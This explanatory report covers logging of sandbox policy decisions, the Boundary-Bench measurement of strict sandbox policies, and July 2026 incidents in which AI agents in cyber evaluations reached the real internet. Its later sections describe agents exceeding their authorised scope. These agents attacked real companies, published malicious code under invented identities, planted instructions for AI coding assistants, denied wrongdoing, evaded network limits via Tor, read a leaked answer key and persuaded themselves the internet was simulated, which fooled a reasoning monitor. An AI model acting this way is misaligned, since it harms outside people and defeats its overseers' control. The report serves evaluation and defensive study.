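In the small policy from the first section, a newly installed package tried to send usage statistics to its maker and the network proxy denied the connection. A useful record of that verdict might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 18 November 2026, 14:02:31.407 UTC |
| Run | trial 37 of the package task, tool call 12 (`pnpm install`) |
| Attempted action | `/usr/bin/node`, process 412, tried to connect to `stats.example.com`, port 443 |
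| Enforcement point | network proxy on the host, in enforcing mode |
| Rule | none matched; default deny |
| Policy version | fingerprint `7b1e40c9` |
| Verdict | deny |
| Observed effect | the proxy returned a 403 error and opened no outside connection; `pnpm install` finished with exit code 0 |

No single component in the example has all of this information. The proxy has the program, the destination and the verdict, while the harness has the trial and the tool call. A reviewer needs the two logs joined by process number and time, so both must use the same clock and the harness must log which processes it starts. Without the join, the reviewer would see only that `node` tried to reach a statistics server, and could not tell whether the agent requested the connection or a package attempted it without the agent requesting it.

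The policy version matters because the rules can change during a test, for example when an operator approves a new address. OpenShell logs a fingerprint of the policy each time it reloads one, so a reader can identify the policy behind a decision from the last such entry before it. NVIDIA's *Which agent runtime lets me replay or review all policy decisions made* (2026) adds that the command `openshell policy list` shows when each revision became active. Including the fingerprint in every record is safer, because a reader can then identify the policy even if the reload entry is lost.

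### Attempt, decision, execution and effect

The sample has separate entries for the attempt, the verdict and the effect because an attempt can occur without a verdict, and a verdict without an effect. Docker similarly uses separate categories of audit record for policy decisions and for what happened after an action ran.

A log can contain an approval for a request that never went through. When an address needs a person's approval, Docker blocks the request and writes a record. If the user approves, Docker writes a second record with the same request ID, but the approval applies only to later requests, and Docker does not retry the original one. If the user dismisses the question, Docker writes no second record. If the user approves but Docker cannot apply the approval, the second record is a denial.

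An allowed action can also fail for unrelated reasons. OpenShell may permit a connection to a server that is unreachable, and the agent then gets a different error from the one for a policy denial. A prohibited action can run despite the verdict if the policy is in observe mode or the check comes too late, as AgentSentinel's sometimes did.

Effects are the hardest part to record because many happen where the tester can't observe them. If an agent uploads a harmful file to a public site, the tester's log ends with a successful upload, and the damage happens later on the computers of people who download the file. A verdict record can contain only what the tester's own systems observed, and it should label its contents that way.

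### Keeping the log away from the agent

During a security test, an agent may well gain administrator rights inside the sandbox, and it could then edit or delete any log of its actions stored there. Deleting the sandbox after the test may also delete the log.

OpenShell used to have this weakness. NVIDIA's *Accessing Logs*, whose sample entries date from April 2026, told users to read the log files from a shell inside the sandbox. Only those files were a complete record. OpenShell also sent a copy to its gateway, the program that manages the sandboxes, but that copy could lose events under load and disappeared when the gateway restarted. According to NVIDIA's newer documentation, the supervisor writes the log in its own file system, separate from the agent's. Docker runs its proxy on the host.

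A log can be incomplete even if it is stored elsewhere. OpenShell's log writers can drop events when the system is busy, although NVIDIA promises a "complete decision log" on its page about replaying decisions. OpenShell starts a new file each day and keeps three, so a sandbox that runs all week has lost Monday's log by Friday unless someone has copied it. According to NVIDIA's *Observability Overview*, the one-line entries are always on, but users have to switch on the full machine-readable records and the export to an outside collector. At startup, OpenShell logs whether it could apply the kernel's file rules, in a different place from its network decisions, but NVIDIA lists no entry for an individual file that the kernel refused to open.

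A log can make tampering visible. *Event Schema*, the documentation of an audit log for AI tools, describes events that each have a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the event's content, and include the hash of the event before. If someone changes or removes an event in the middle, the hashes no longer match. They still match if someone rewrites the whole file and recomputes every hash, or cuts off the end. To detect those changes, the tester has to copy the latest hash to another machine at intervals. Hashes also can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

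### What the entries support

A denial in enforcing mode is good evidence that a program in the sandbox attempted something outside the policy and that the enforcement point stopped it, but it is weak evidence of what the agent intended. Package managers usually retry a failed download, so one address missing from the allowlist can produce several identical denials without any new decision by the agent.

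Counts of tool calls mislead in the same way, so a reviewer needs the content of the calls to tell a refusal from an attack. AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models that each attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks ten times. One model used the flag-submission tool 60,000 times in its 710 attempts. In about 30% of those transcripts, it spent nearly the whole run submitting variants of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", though the count alone looks like frantic guessing.

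Allowed actions deserve as much attention as denied ones. Robinson (2026), in *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment, Configuration, and Evidence*, recounts a test of Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model. The testing firm, Frontier Security, used an allowlist meant for package maintenance, which left GitHub reachable. The model downloaded the benchmark's repository from there and read the answer key. The policy permitted that connection, so a review limited to denials would have missed it. A list of allowed connections would have helped only if someone had asked why the task required that repository.

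AISI's July 2026 test included open internet access by design, so going online broke no rule. General security monitoring raised the alert after detecting data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. AISI found that the unsanctioned activity had by then been going on for about three days.

An empty log is the hardest to interpret. It can mean that the agent attempted nothing forbidden, that the enforcement point did not cover the action, that the log writer dropped the entry, or that the file has since expired. The most misleading case is a network that someone connected by mistake without a proxy. It produces no verdicts, so its log of denials looks the same as that of an agent that attempted nothing forbidden. A tester can guard against this by having a script request a forbidden address at the start and end of every trial. If those two denials are missing from the log, the tester should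 not rely on the rest of it.

### Searching transcripts instead

Without useful verdicts, reviewers have to search transcripts for signs of what happened. Anthropic did this after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have had internet access. The review found six runs, from three incidents, in which a model had broken into real systems. It began on 23 July 2026 and found all three incidents by the next day, though the earliest dated from April. Anthropic conceded that it and its testing partner, Irregular, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the open connection sooner.

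The review was also incomplete. Anthropic later said it had relied on an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set from runs that also had internet access. Staff found those transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and identified a fourth incident from January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. The first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2%, for signs of internet access such as public network addresses. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

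That is fairly strong evidence against another incident that left obvious traces. It is weaker evidence that no other run went online unnoticed, because the first stage could use only the transcripts and the second covered only what the first had flagged. A transcript contains the instructions, the model's text, its tool calls and whatever the tools returned, so if an installed program contacts a server without printing anything, the address may never appear. A full log of each run's outgoing connections would have shown directly which runs had reached the internet, although someone would still have had to judge what the agents did there.

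A model that reviews a run can also be swayed by the agent's own account of it. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the three incidents from July. The monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation. A connection log avoids this problem because it records the destination, not the agent's description of it. Anthropic's monitors that can block actions during a run did catch the behaviour reliably.

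Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives another reason why such reviews are difficult. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks because the test requires them, and ordinary monitoring tools flag nearly all of them. The harmful cases occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Irregular concludes that a monitor must take each test's design into account. An allowlist of the test's own machines provides part of that context, because it can be used to distinguish an attack on a permitted target from one on a stranger's server, even when the commands are identical.

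AISI reviewed its 122 runs from July using automated scanning and expert reading. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI then scanned around 40,000 past transcripts, with close to four million messages, for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. How much such a scan can find depends on its design. In the study of 6,390 transcripts, AISI used keyword searches and a language model that labelled messages one at a time, without access to the agent's tool calls or reasoning. This approach, which AISI called rudimentary, worked for spotting refusals, but an attack spread over many harmless-looking steps could easily go undetected.

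CAISI, the US government's counterpart to AISI, gives its reviewing models more guidance. Its system, built on Inspect, uses language models to score transcripts for cheating. The models work from a list of each benchmark's known risks, with examples of what to include and exclude and a category for anything else. A separate flag marks cases where the cheating led directly to a solved task. A reviewer with that list might have caught Kimi K3's use of the answer key, which no sandbox denial would have revealed.

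## How much does a strict policy change the test result?

The most detailed measurement is Boundary-Bench, which Davidovich and colleagues published in August 2026. Boundary-Bench tested coding agents on the same tasks with and without a strict sandbox policy. The agents passed 74% of trials without restrictions and 59% under the strictest policy. Only about half of the lost passes were on tasks that the agents could have solved within the rules. Most of the others were on tasks that the policy had made impossible.

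The tasks come from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 jobs that an agent does from a command line. According to Harbor, the platform that distributes the benchmark, they include debugging code, assembling proteins for synthesis and fixing security vulnerabilities. *Terminal-Bench*, the paper that introduced version 2.0, reports that each task has a human-written solution and tests that check the agent's work.

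### Three policy levels

The researchers tested twelve models, each in one harness. Four Claude models ran in Claude Code, three GPT-5.6 models in Codex, and Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build. Kimi K3, GLM-5.2, Qwen3.7 Max and MiniMax M3 ran in a harness called Terminus-2. Each model attempted every task three times at each of three policy levels, for 9,612 trials in all.

At the first level, the control, the agent runs as root with an open network and can write anywhere. The second level removes only root access. The third, "NIST-derived high", was inspired by the catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards institute. It blocks the ways to regain root, makes the system directories read-only, and sends all network traffic through a proxy that allows only 205 domains.

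That allowlist is adapted from the default one for Claude Code on the web, and covers package registries, code hosts and large cloud services. The researchers chose not to fit it to the benchmark. The published solutions to 36 of the tasks need the network. Together they use 30 domains, and the allowlist covers nine of them. The agent can still read files everywhere, and it can write in its working folder, temporary folders and a few folders that the harness needs.

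The agent discovers these limits only through ordinary system errors:

| Attempted action | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Contact a domain that is not on the allowlist | HTTP error 403 |
| Connect without going through the proxy | "connection refused" |
| Write to a system directory | `EROFS`, the error for a read-only file system |
| Change the firewall or open a raw network socket | `EPERM`, the error for a forbidden operation |

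Before each trial, probes check the sandbox. Some attempt forbidden operations to confirm that they fail. Others try to get around the restrictions, for example through a nested shell or by connecting to a bare IP address. The rest confirm that permitted operations still work. If a required probe fails, the researchers discard the sandbox and start another, so that a faulty sandbox doesn't count against the agent. The probes run only at the start, so they could miss a restriction that stops working halfway through.

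### Every agent scored lower and cost more

The table compares the control with the strictest level. Losses are in percentage points, and the last column is the increase in the average cost of running all 89 tasks once.

| Model | Passed, control | Passed, strictest | Loss, all 89 tasks | Loss, 82 solvable tasks | Cost increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 7.1 | 2.4 | 167% |
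| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 74.2% | 9.7 | 3.2 | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 67.8% | 11.2 | 4.0 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.9% | 63.3% | 11.6 | 4.1 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 77.5% | 65.2% | 12.3 | 6.1 | 35% |
| MiniMax M3 | 59.6% | 44.2% | 15.4 | 10.9 | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 79.0% | 63.3% | 15.7 | 9.7 | 23% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 56.9% | 40.4% | 16.5 | 11.8 | 34% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.3% | 54.7% | 17.6 | 12.2 | 47% |
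| GLM-5.2 | 73.4% | 55.8% | 17.6 | 13.0 | 31% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 53.9% | 18.0 | 12.2 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 55.1% | 18.3 | 13.5 | 21% |

Grok 4.5 lost the least, 7.1 points, but its cost rose by 167.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna had the smallest cost increase, 16.0%, but nearly the largest loss. A score from an open sandbox is therefore a poor predictor of performance in a closed one. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 are 1.5 points apart in the control and 8.2 points apart under the strictest policy.

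Removing root access caused most of the loss, lowering the result by 12.3 points on average. Adding the file rules, the allowlist and the rest of the privilege lockdown brought the loss to 14.3 points. That 2-point difference may understate the effect of the added rules. An ordinary user generally can't write to system directories, so removing root already does part of what the file rules do. Davidovich and colleagues never tested the allowlist alone, and it might have lowered the result by more than 2 points for an agent that kept root.

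The harness also affects the score. The strictest policy lowered Grok 4.5's score by 13.9 points in Codex, about twice as much as in Grok Build. Moving GPT-5.6 Luna from Codex to Grok Build lowered its score in the control from 71.9% to 34.5%, about twice the drop that policy caused for Luna in Codex.

Agents seldom gave up when they met a restriction. On the tasks that remained solvable, the share of trials that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. The share that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. The Terminus-2 agents accounted for most of the extra timeouts, while the Codex agents mostly submitted wrong solutions before time ran out. About 59% of the extra failures were timeouts, so a longer time limit might well have prevented some of them.

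The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times per condition on two tasks to find out where the money went. On the task that involves building the CompCert compiler, it did about as well under the strictest policy as in the control. On the task that involves training an image classifier, its success rate fell from 90% to 29%. The median cost roughly tripled on both. The agent spent almost all of the extra money on workarounds, such as rebuilding a set of tools from source because it could not install them normally. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

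### Where the lost passes went

Before blaming the agents for a lower score, the researchers checked whether each task could still be solved under the strictest policy. The benchmark's own solutions still worked for 50 of the 89 tasks, and the researchers wrote new solutions that followed the policy for another 32. The last seven were "blocked by design" because they required something the policy prohibited. Six of these required the agent to write to a read-only location, such as putting a graphics program in `/usr/local/bin`. The seventh required a file available only from Hugging Face, a model and dataset sharing site that was not on the allowlist.

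They also looked for graders that rejected valid work, and found five that checked for a detail the task didn't require. In one task, the agent has to build the database program SQLite and make it available by name. Under the policy, agents built it in their own workspace, but the grader checked only where root would have installed it, so all 36 trials failed. After the researchers changed the grader to check the workspace too, 29 of the 36 passed. A similar fix turned seven failures into passes on a second task, and the other three fixes changed nothing.

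Claude Sonnet 5 had 49 fewer passes under the strictest policy than in the control, with 33 of the lost passes on the 82 solvable tasks and 16 on the seven impossible ones. Its total fell from 196 to 147 out of 267 on all 89 tasks, and from 178 to 145 out of 246 on the solvable tasks. These counts are converted back from percentages.

These scores predate the grader repairs. Sonnet 5 had three trials on each of the two tasks where a repair helped, so it could have regained at most six passes. The second column gives the same breakdown for all twelve agents.

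| | Claude Sonnet 5 | All twelve agents |
|---|---|---|
| Passes lost under the strictest policy | 49 | 457 |
| Lost on the seven impossible tasks | 16 | 203 |
| Lost because a grader rejected valid work | 0 to 6 | 36 |
| Remaining loss | 27 to 33 | 218 |

Sonnet 5 lost 16 passes on the impossible tasks, which is 6 points when divided by all 267 trials. Subtracting its 13.5-point loss on solvable tasks from its 18.3-point loss on all tasks gives 4.8 points instead, but that subtraction is invalid because the two percentages have different denominators.

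Sonnet 5 also passed two trials on the supposedly impossible tasks, probably on the Hugging Face task, which asks for the number of tokens in a dataset. At least 13 trials across the twelve agents passed that task under the strictest policy by submitting the correct number, 79586. In at least one of these trials, the agent had neither downloaded the dataset nor counted anything. It may have remembered the answer from training, and the grader checked only whether the number was in the file. Other graders in the same benchmark made the opposite error and failed good work.

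The remaining 218 lost passes, or 7.4 points on the solvable tasks, are the best estimate of how much the policy hurt the agents' performance, but they still include a doubtful case. In a statistics task, the agents passed 32 of 36 trials in the control and none under the strictest policy. Nearly all of them had computed the right answer, but they installed the required package where only their own script could find it, so the grader's checks, which ran in a new session, failed. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the user wanted a working installation or only the statistics.

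Most of the drop came from the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, where the success rate fell from 70.3% to 54.5% after the repairs. On the 50 tasks whose original solution still worked, it went from 73.8% to 71.8%, a change indistinguishable from noise. Replaying the known solutions, which requires no AI model, therefore predicts fairly well on which tasks a policy will lower the scores.

### What the agents ran into

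Davidovich and colleagues also counted blocked actions. They combined the enforcement points' own logs with error messages in the transcripts, counting denials that appeared in both only once. Many stored transcripts were missing text because they had exceeded a size limit. An incomplete transcript can show that a denial occurred but not that none did, so the researchers counted only trials with complete evidence, which were 2,051 of the 3,204 trials under the strictest policy. The method gave plausible results at the other two levels, finding no blocked actions in the control and only privilege denials when the agent had lost only root access.

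| Type of denial | Number | Trials with at least one | Average in those trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 5,250 | 500 | 10.5 |
| Privilege | 392 | 283 | 1.4 |
| File | 158 | 158 | 1.0 |
| All | 5,800 | 675 | 8.6 |

About two thirds of the trials recorded no denials. An estimated 62% of network denials were repeat attempts to reach a destination that the proxy had already blocked in the same trial, which leaves roughly 2,000 first attempts. One trial included 86 repeat attempts to reach the same destination. Some repeats may be automatic retries by package installers. Five tasks produced more than half of all denials, and 14 produced none.

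On the 32 tasks that needed a new solution, agents passed 66.2% of trials without a denial and 46.7% of those with one. The denials may have caused some of these failures, but harder tasks could also produce more denials and more failures. The counts are also uneven, because Grok 4.5 had complete evidence for only 213 of its 801 trials across the three levels. An agent that guesses the policy and never tests it triggers no denials, no matter how much the policy restricts its choices.

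### Checking a security test for solvability

A low score under a strict policy may reflect the policy more than the agent's ability. This is especially likely in security tests, because hacking often requires capabilities that a strict policy blocks. For example, some network scanners use raw sockets, which the strictest level of Boundary-Bench blocks. A tester who ran a capture-the-flag task under that policy might conclude that the agent can't map a network, when nobody could have mapped it with raw sockets from inside the sandbox.

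Testers can check whether a task is still solvable under a policy by replaying a known solution with the same user account, network rules and file permissions as the agent. If the solution fails, the tester can look for another route within the rules. If there seems to be none, the tester should change the task or the policy, or report the task separately. An agent given an impossible task may also start looking for a way around the rules. The tester needs to check the grader under the same policy too, because it may read the result from a place where the agent can no longer write. The tester has to repeat both checks whenever the policy changes.

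A task can be harder under a policy even when a permitted solution exists. One Boundary-Bench task asks the agent to set up a web server that publishes whatever users upload through Git, a tool for managing code. The original solution installs standard software as root. To stay within the policy, the researchers had to build a substitute login server inside the workspace, and the agents' success rate fell from 58.3% to 19.4%. Failures on this task therefore reflect its added difficulty as well as the agents' limits. The agents also weren't told about the policy, so a tester who lists the restrictions in the prompt might see a smaller drop.

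### How far the numbers carry

Boundary-Bench measures general coding, and its results may not carry over to hacking. It also ran only three trials per task and condition, and agent scores vary considerably from run to run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) found that scores based on a single attempt per task could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run was picked. The average loss across twelve agents is much more reliable than the ranking of two agents a point apart. Boundary-Bench's four authors all work at Accomplish AI, which paid for the tests. They have published their code, so others can repeat the work.

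Other features of a test can change scores by similar amounts. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) found that changing only the computing resources made a 6-point difference to a Claude model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 between the tightest and loosest limits. Boundary-Bench kept each task's processor and memory limits the same at every policy level, so differences in those limits do not explain its results. But an agent that has to build software from source may need more memory than one that can install it, so some of the measured loss could come from the combination of a strict policy and tight resources.

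Faults in the benchmark can matter just as much. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Their fixes, released as version 2.1, raised scores by up to 12 points. Boundary-Bench uses version 2.1 and still exposed five faulty graders, partly because some of the faults are harmless when the agent has root. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, which recalibrates the tasks' time and memory limits and drops tasks that had become too easy.

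The model providers' safety filters had a much smaller effect. They intervened in 98 of the 9,612 trials, and did so no more often under the strictest policy than in the control. In the control, they lowered no agent's score by more than 2.2 points, which is reassuring, but only for coding tests.

For anyone running a security test, the biggest gap is that Davidovich and colleagues measured the policy's drawbacks but not how much security it provides. Their strictest level is strict by the standards of office software, but its allowlist includes GitHub, where Kimi K3 found an answer key in Frontier Security's test, and every address under `amazonaws.com`, where anybody can rent storage. An attacking agent could send data to many places.

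### What other defences cost

Earlier studies usually measured a single defence with its rules on or off. CaMeL and Progent, both from 2025, protect an agent from instructions an attacker planted in its emails or files. In CaMeL, a model writes a program to carry out the user's request, and an interpreter tracks where each value came from and applies security rules to the program's actions. In Progent, a model writes an allowlist of tool calls for the task and updates it as the task proceeds. A separate solver detects any update that would permit more than before and holds it for approval.

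The original results were encouraging. CaMeL lost several points of task success and used 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the office and banking benchmark that Palumbo and colleagues also used, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval, although in the main experiment the system approved them all automatically. The agent and the policy writer both used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

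Strict policies reduce task completion much more with weaker models. In November 2026, *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama) tested Progent and CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. The models completed 59.4% of ordinary tasks without a defence, 43.8% under Progent and 24.9% under CaMeL. The small models wrote poor policies for Progent and programs for CaMeL that often would not run. *CapLite* promotes its own defence, but *AgentSys* (2026) also reports poor results for CaMeL with a small model. Using GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL completed 30% of tasks and used more than seven times as many tokens as an undefended agent.

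Even with a stronger model, a strict policy still lowers performance if the task is hard to plan in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. It introduces a benchmark in which every task does, and tests the defences on it with GPT-4o. CaMeL did badly because it depends on the initial plan. Progent's performance also dropped sharply, because it is harder to write an accurate policy when the agent has more tools. Hacking is among the hardest tasks to plan in advance, so a policy written at the start would probably fit it poorly too.

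*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, March 2026) studied a different kind of check. The agents handled airline and shop requests on a customer-service benchmark, while a second copy of the same model reviewed each action and sent rule-breaking ones back for revision. The table compares these results with those of Xu and colleagues.

| Defence and models | Tasks completed, without → with | Tokens per task, without → with |
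|---|---|---|
| Progent, 15 open-weight models | 59.4% → 43.8% | 28,000 → 63,400 |
| CaMeL, 15 open-weight models | 59.4% → 24.9% | 28,000 → 93,700 |
| Reviewer, GPT-OSS-20B, airline tasks | 22.7% → 23.3% | 32,500 → 90,100 |
| Reviewer, GLM-4-9B, airline tasks | 28.7% → 25.3% | 58,300 → 128,700 |

The reviewer doubled or nearly tripled token use but hardly changed the success rate. It didn't make the successful runs much safer either. Most of them still broke a rule, often because the model had made up a customer's details to get past an identity check.

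Sah and colleagues emphasise that agents rarely recovered after a rejection, but these agents failed most tasks even without one. They completed 21.3% of tasks when nothing had gone wrong and 18.7% when a rejection was the only problem, so a rejection alone may have done little harm. They completed only 7.7% when a rejection was combined with a technical error, such as an invalid tool call. The two models tested have only 9 and 20 billion parameters, and a stronger agent might respond to a rejection quite differently. An August 2026 survey, *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, found no independent replication of the study and rated the certainty of the study's main finding "very low".

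## What happened when test agents had open internet access?

An agent with open internet access avoids many of the failed downloads and workarounds that Boundary-Bench recorded, but an attacking agent can also reach people outside the test. Two serious cases came to light in July 2026. AISI had opened the connection on purpose, while in tests that Irregular built for Anthropic it was open by mistake. This difference matters when judging the agents, because those in Anthropic's tests had been told in their prompt that they were offline.

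### AISI's cyber ranges

AISI ran seven models on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. Of the 122 runs, 43 used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the prompt identified the networks that the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope. AISI had given the agents internet access partly so that they could download tools, but the prompt didn't specify what else they could or could not do with it.

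AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one run. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs.

That is about one Mythos 5 run in five, but the figure is a poor estimate of how often the model would do this, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used what it had left. GPT-5.6 Sol also reused an access token that another company's agent had left publicly visible.

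Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a Mythos 5 agent. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reproduced parts of AISI's technical report on his blog, including a diagram of this run. The agent searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and found a real open-source project, which it apparently mistook for part of the task. It then submitted a change containing malicious code. To get the project's two maintainers to accept the change, it emailed them both under invented identities and endorsed the change from a second account. It also hid instructions in a bug report, hoping someone's AI coding assistant would follow them.

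When another user warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It then used its second account to post a supposedly independent review supporting the denial. According to AISI's summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to wait a few minutes between the two posts so they would not look coordinated. iTnews reports that the agent also replaced the malicious code with a new variant while claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. AISI's timeline of the run covers 34.5 hours.

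A maintainer refused the change. The user who raised the alarm had opened the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no resulting harm, but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were careful and not because of a technical barrier.

GPT-5.6 Sol took two less dramatic actions. While looking for a way into the range, the agent registered accounts with outside network services and tried to get around limits on how many requests it could make. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the public internet. The setup did not work, and OpenAI reports no evidence that any outside system contacted the server.

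On the morning of 28 July, Tor traffic from the Mythos 5 agent triggered AISI's alert. The agent was trying to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code change. AISI declared a security incident, and within an hour of the alert it had terminated every run and isolated the machines. It also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

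### The tests that Irregular built for Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed four incidents, involving four models and seven runs. Each run lasted about 10 to 34 hours. The tasks were capture-the-flag challenges, and the prompts did not limit where the agent could look for the flag. Anthropic attributes the open internet connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular.

| Model | State of the task | What the agent did | What ended the run |
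|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | The agent had accidentally made its own target unreachable | Took over a third party's machine and read one person's details | Token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | The agent had failed to get the flag from the intended target | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's server stopped responding |
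| Internal research model | The target had shut down automatically after 24 hours | Scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's systems | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic is unsure what the intended solution was | Published a malicious software package and used credentials leaked by a system that installed it | Session timed out |

Anthropic considers the Opus 4.7 runs the most damaging. The agents obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows of real data, and in one run the agent deleted a user's account. Anthropic reports that this agent spent about 1,800 actions trying to break into its intended target before it found the wrong one.

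The four models interpreted their situations differently. Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, and said so in 89% of its answers when Anthropic paused the transcript at various points and asked. But in 75% of them it also said that it had permission, apparently because the company's name matched and the exercise network could reach it. When Anthropic asked who had given that permission, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

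The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet. The security certificates were genuine, but a well-known public storage folder was missing and some replies came back implausibly fast. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model one piece at a time, that copy judged 66% of it to be signs of the real internet, compared with only 31% for the model during the run.

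Mythos 5 barely investigated. It planned to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, because a document in the exercise told employees to install a package that wasn't on PyPI. Early on, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

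Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that scan new software. Mythos 5 took them for scripted characters in the exercise. One system leaked its login credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to enter that company's live database. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 judged 79% of the outputs from this run to come from real systems, but the original agent clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions.

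The early version of Opus 4.6 never claimed to be in a simulation. It treated the machines it was attacking as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and considered that they might belong to someone unconnected with the exercise in only 1%.

### Anthropic's two readings

In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic judged the three incidents it then knew of to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been wrongly told that they were offline, so they arguably had reasonable grounds for treating real systems as simulated. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped on its own.

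A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described the incidents as a failure of both operational security and alignment. In its full assessment in September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had said. It now concludes that the models' reasoning favoured the interpretation that let them continue, and that they were reckless in pursuing the flag.

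The main evidence comes from experiments in which Anthropic edited the transcripts and reran the models from the edited point. Researchers added signs that the systems were real just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package. The share of reruns in which the model acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in around 45%, the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package there. Even then, in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

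The research model's behaviour also looks less reassuring than it did in July. When Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had recognised a real company, it backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions in these experiments more than the individual percentages, because the reruns start partway through a long attack and the model may simply continue what is already in its context. AI models also simulated some of the tool outputs and graded many of the results. Anthropic looked for signs inside the models that their stated beliefs were not genuine, but describes that evidence as weak.

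Anthropic conducted the September assessment itself. It has signed an agreement for METR to carry out an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. AISI was also arranging for METR to review its own case.

### Meta, OpenAI and Irregular's account

Models from two other companies also attacked real systems during the same Irregular tests. OpenAI reports that one of its models attacked a real website that shared a name with the fictional target, then found and used credentials for the site. Meta confirmed a similar case on 6 August. Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it changed the other company's internal systems. An Irregular spokesperson, quoted in The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company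 during testing* (2026), called this the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

Irregular's own account focuses on the matching company name. The exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a company's database. Irregular believed it had invented the company's name and missed that a little-known real domain used it. In the vast majority of runs, the models stayed inside the simulation. Irregular argues that the cases show nothing particularly notable about any model, because the real site lacked common protections and most advanced models could easily have broken into it.

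Irregular also describes the disclosures as "not materially separate incidents" because they had the same cause. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disputes this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, arguing that a shared root cause does not make several incidents one. Anthropic's first report supports Woodward. The three incidents it describes occurred in three different fictional scenarios, and only one involved the matching company name. Irregular has not published a total number of incidents, so outsiders can't calculate how often its tests went wrong.

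### Why there were no denials

These agents could reach the internet without bypassing any network rule, so there was no denial to show when they went outside the exercise.

The systems that blocked the agents belonged to third parties. GitHub restricted some of the AISI agent's traffic, so the agent switched to Tor. PyPI rejected many disposable email addresses before Mythos 5 found a provider that PyPI had not blocked. PyPI's security systems then removed the malicious package within an hour, long before Anthropic or Irregular knew it existed.

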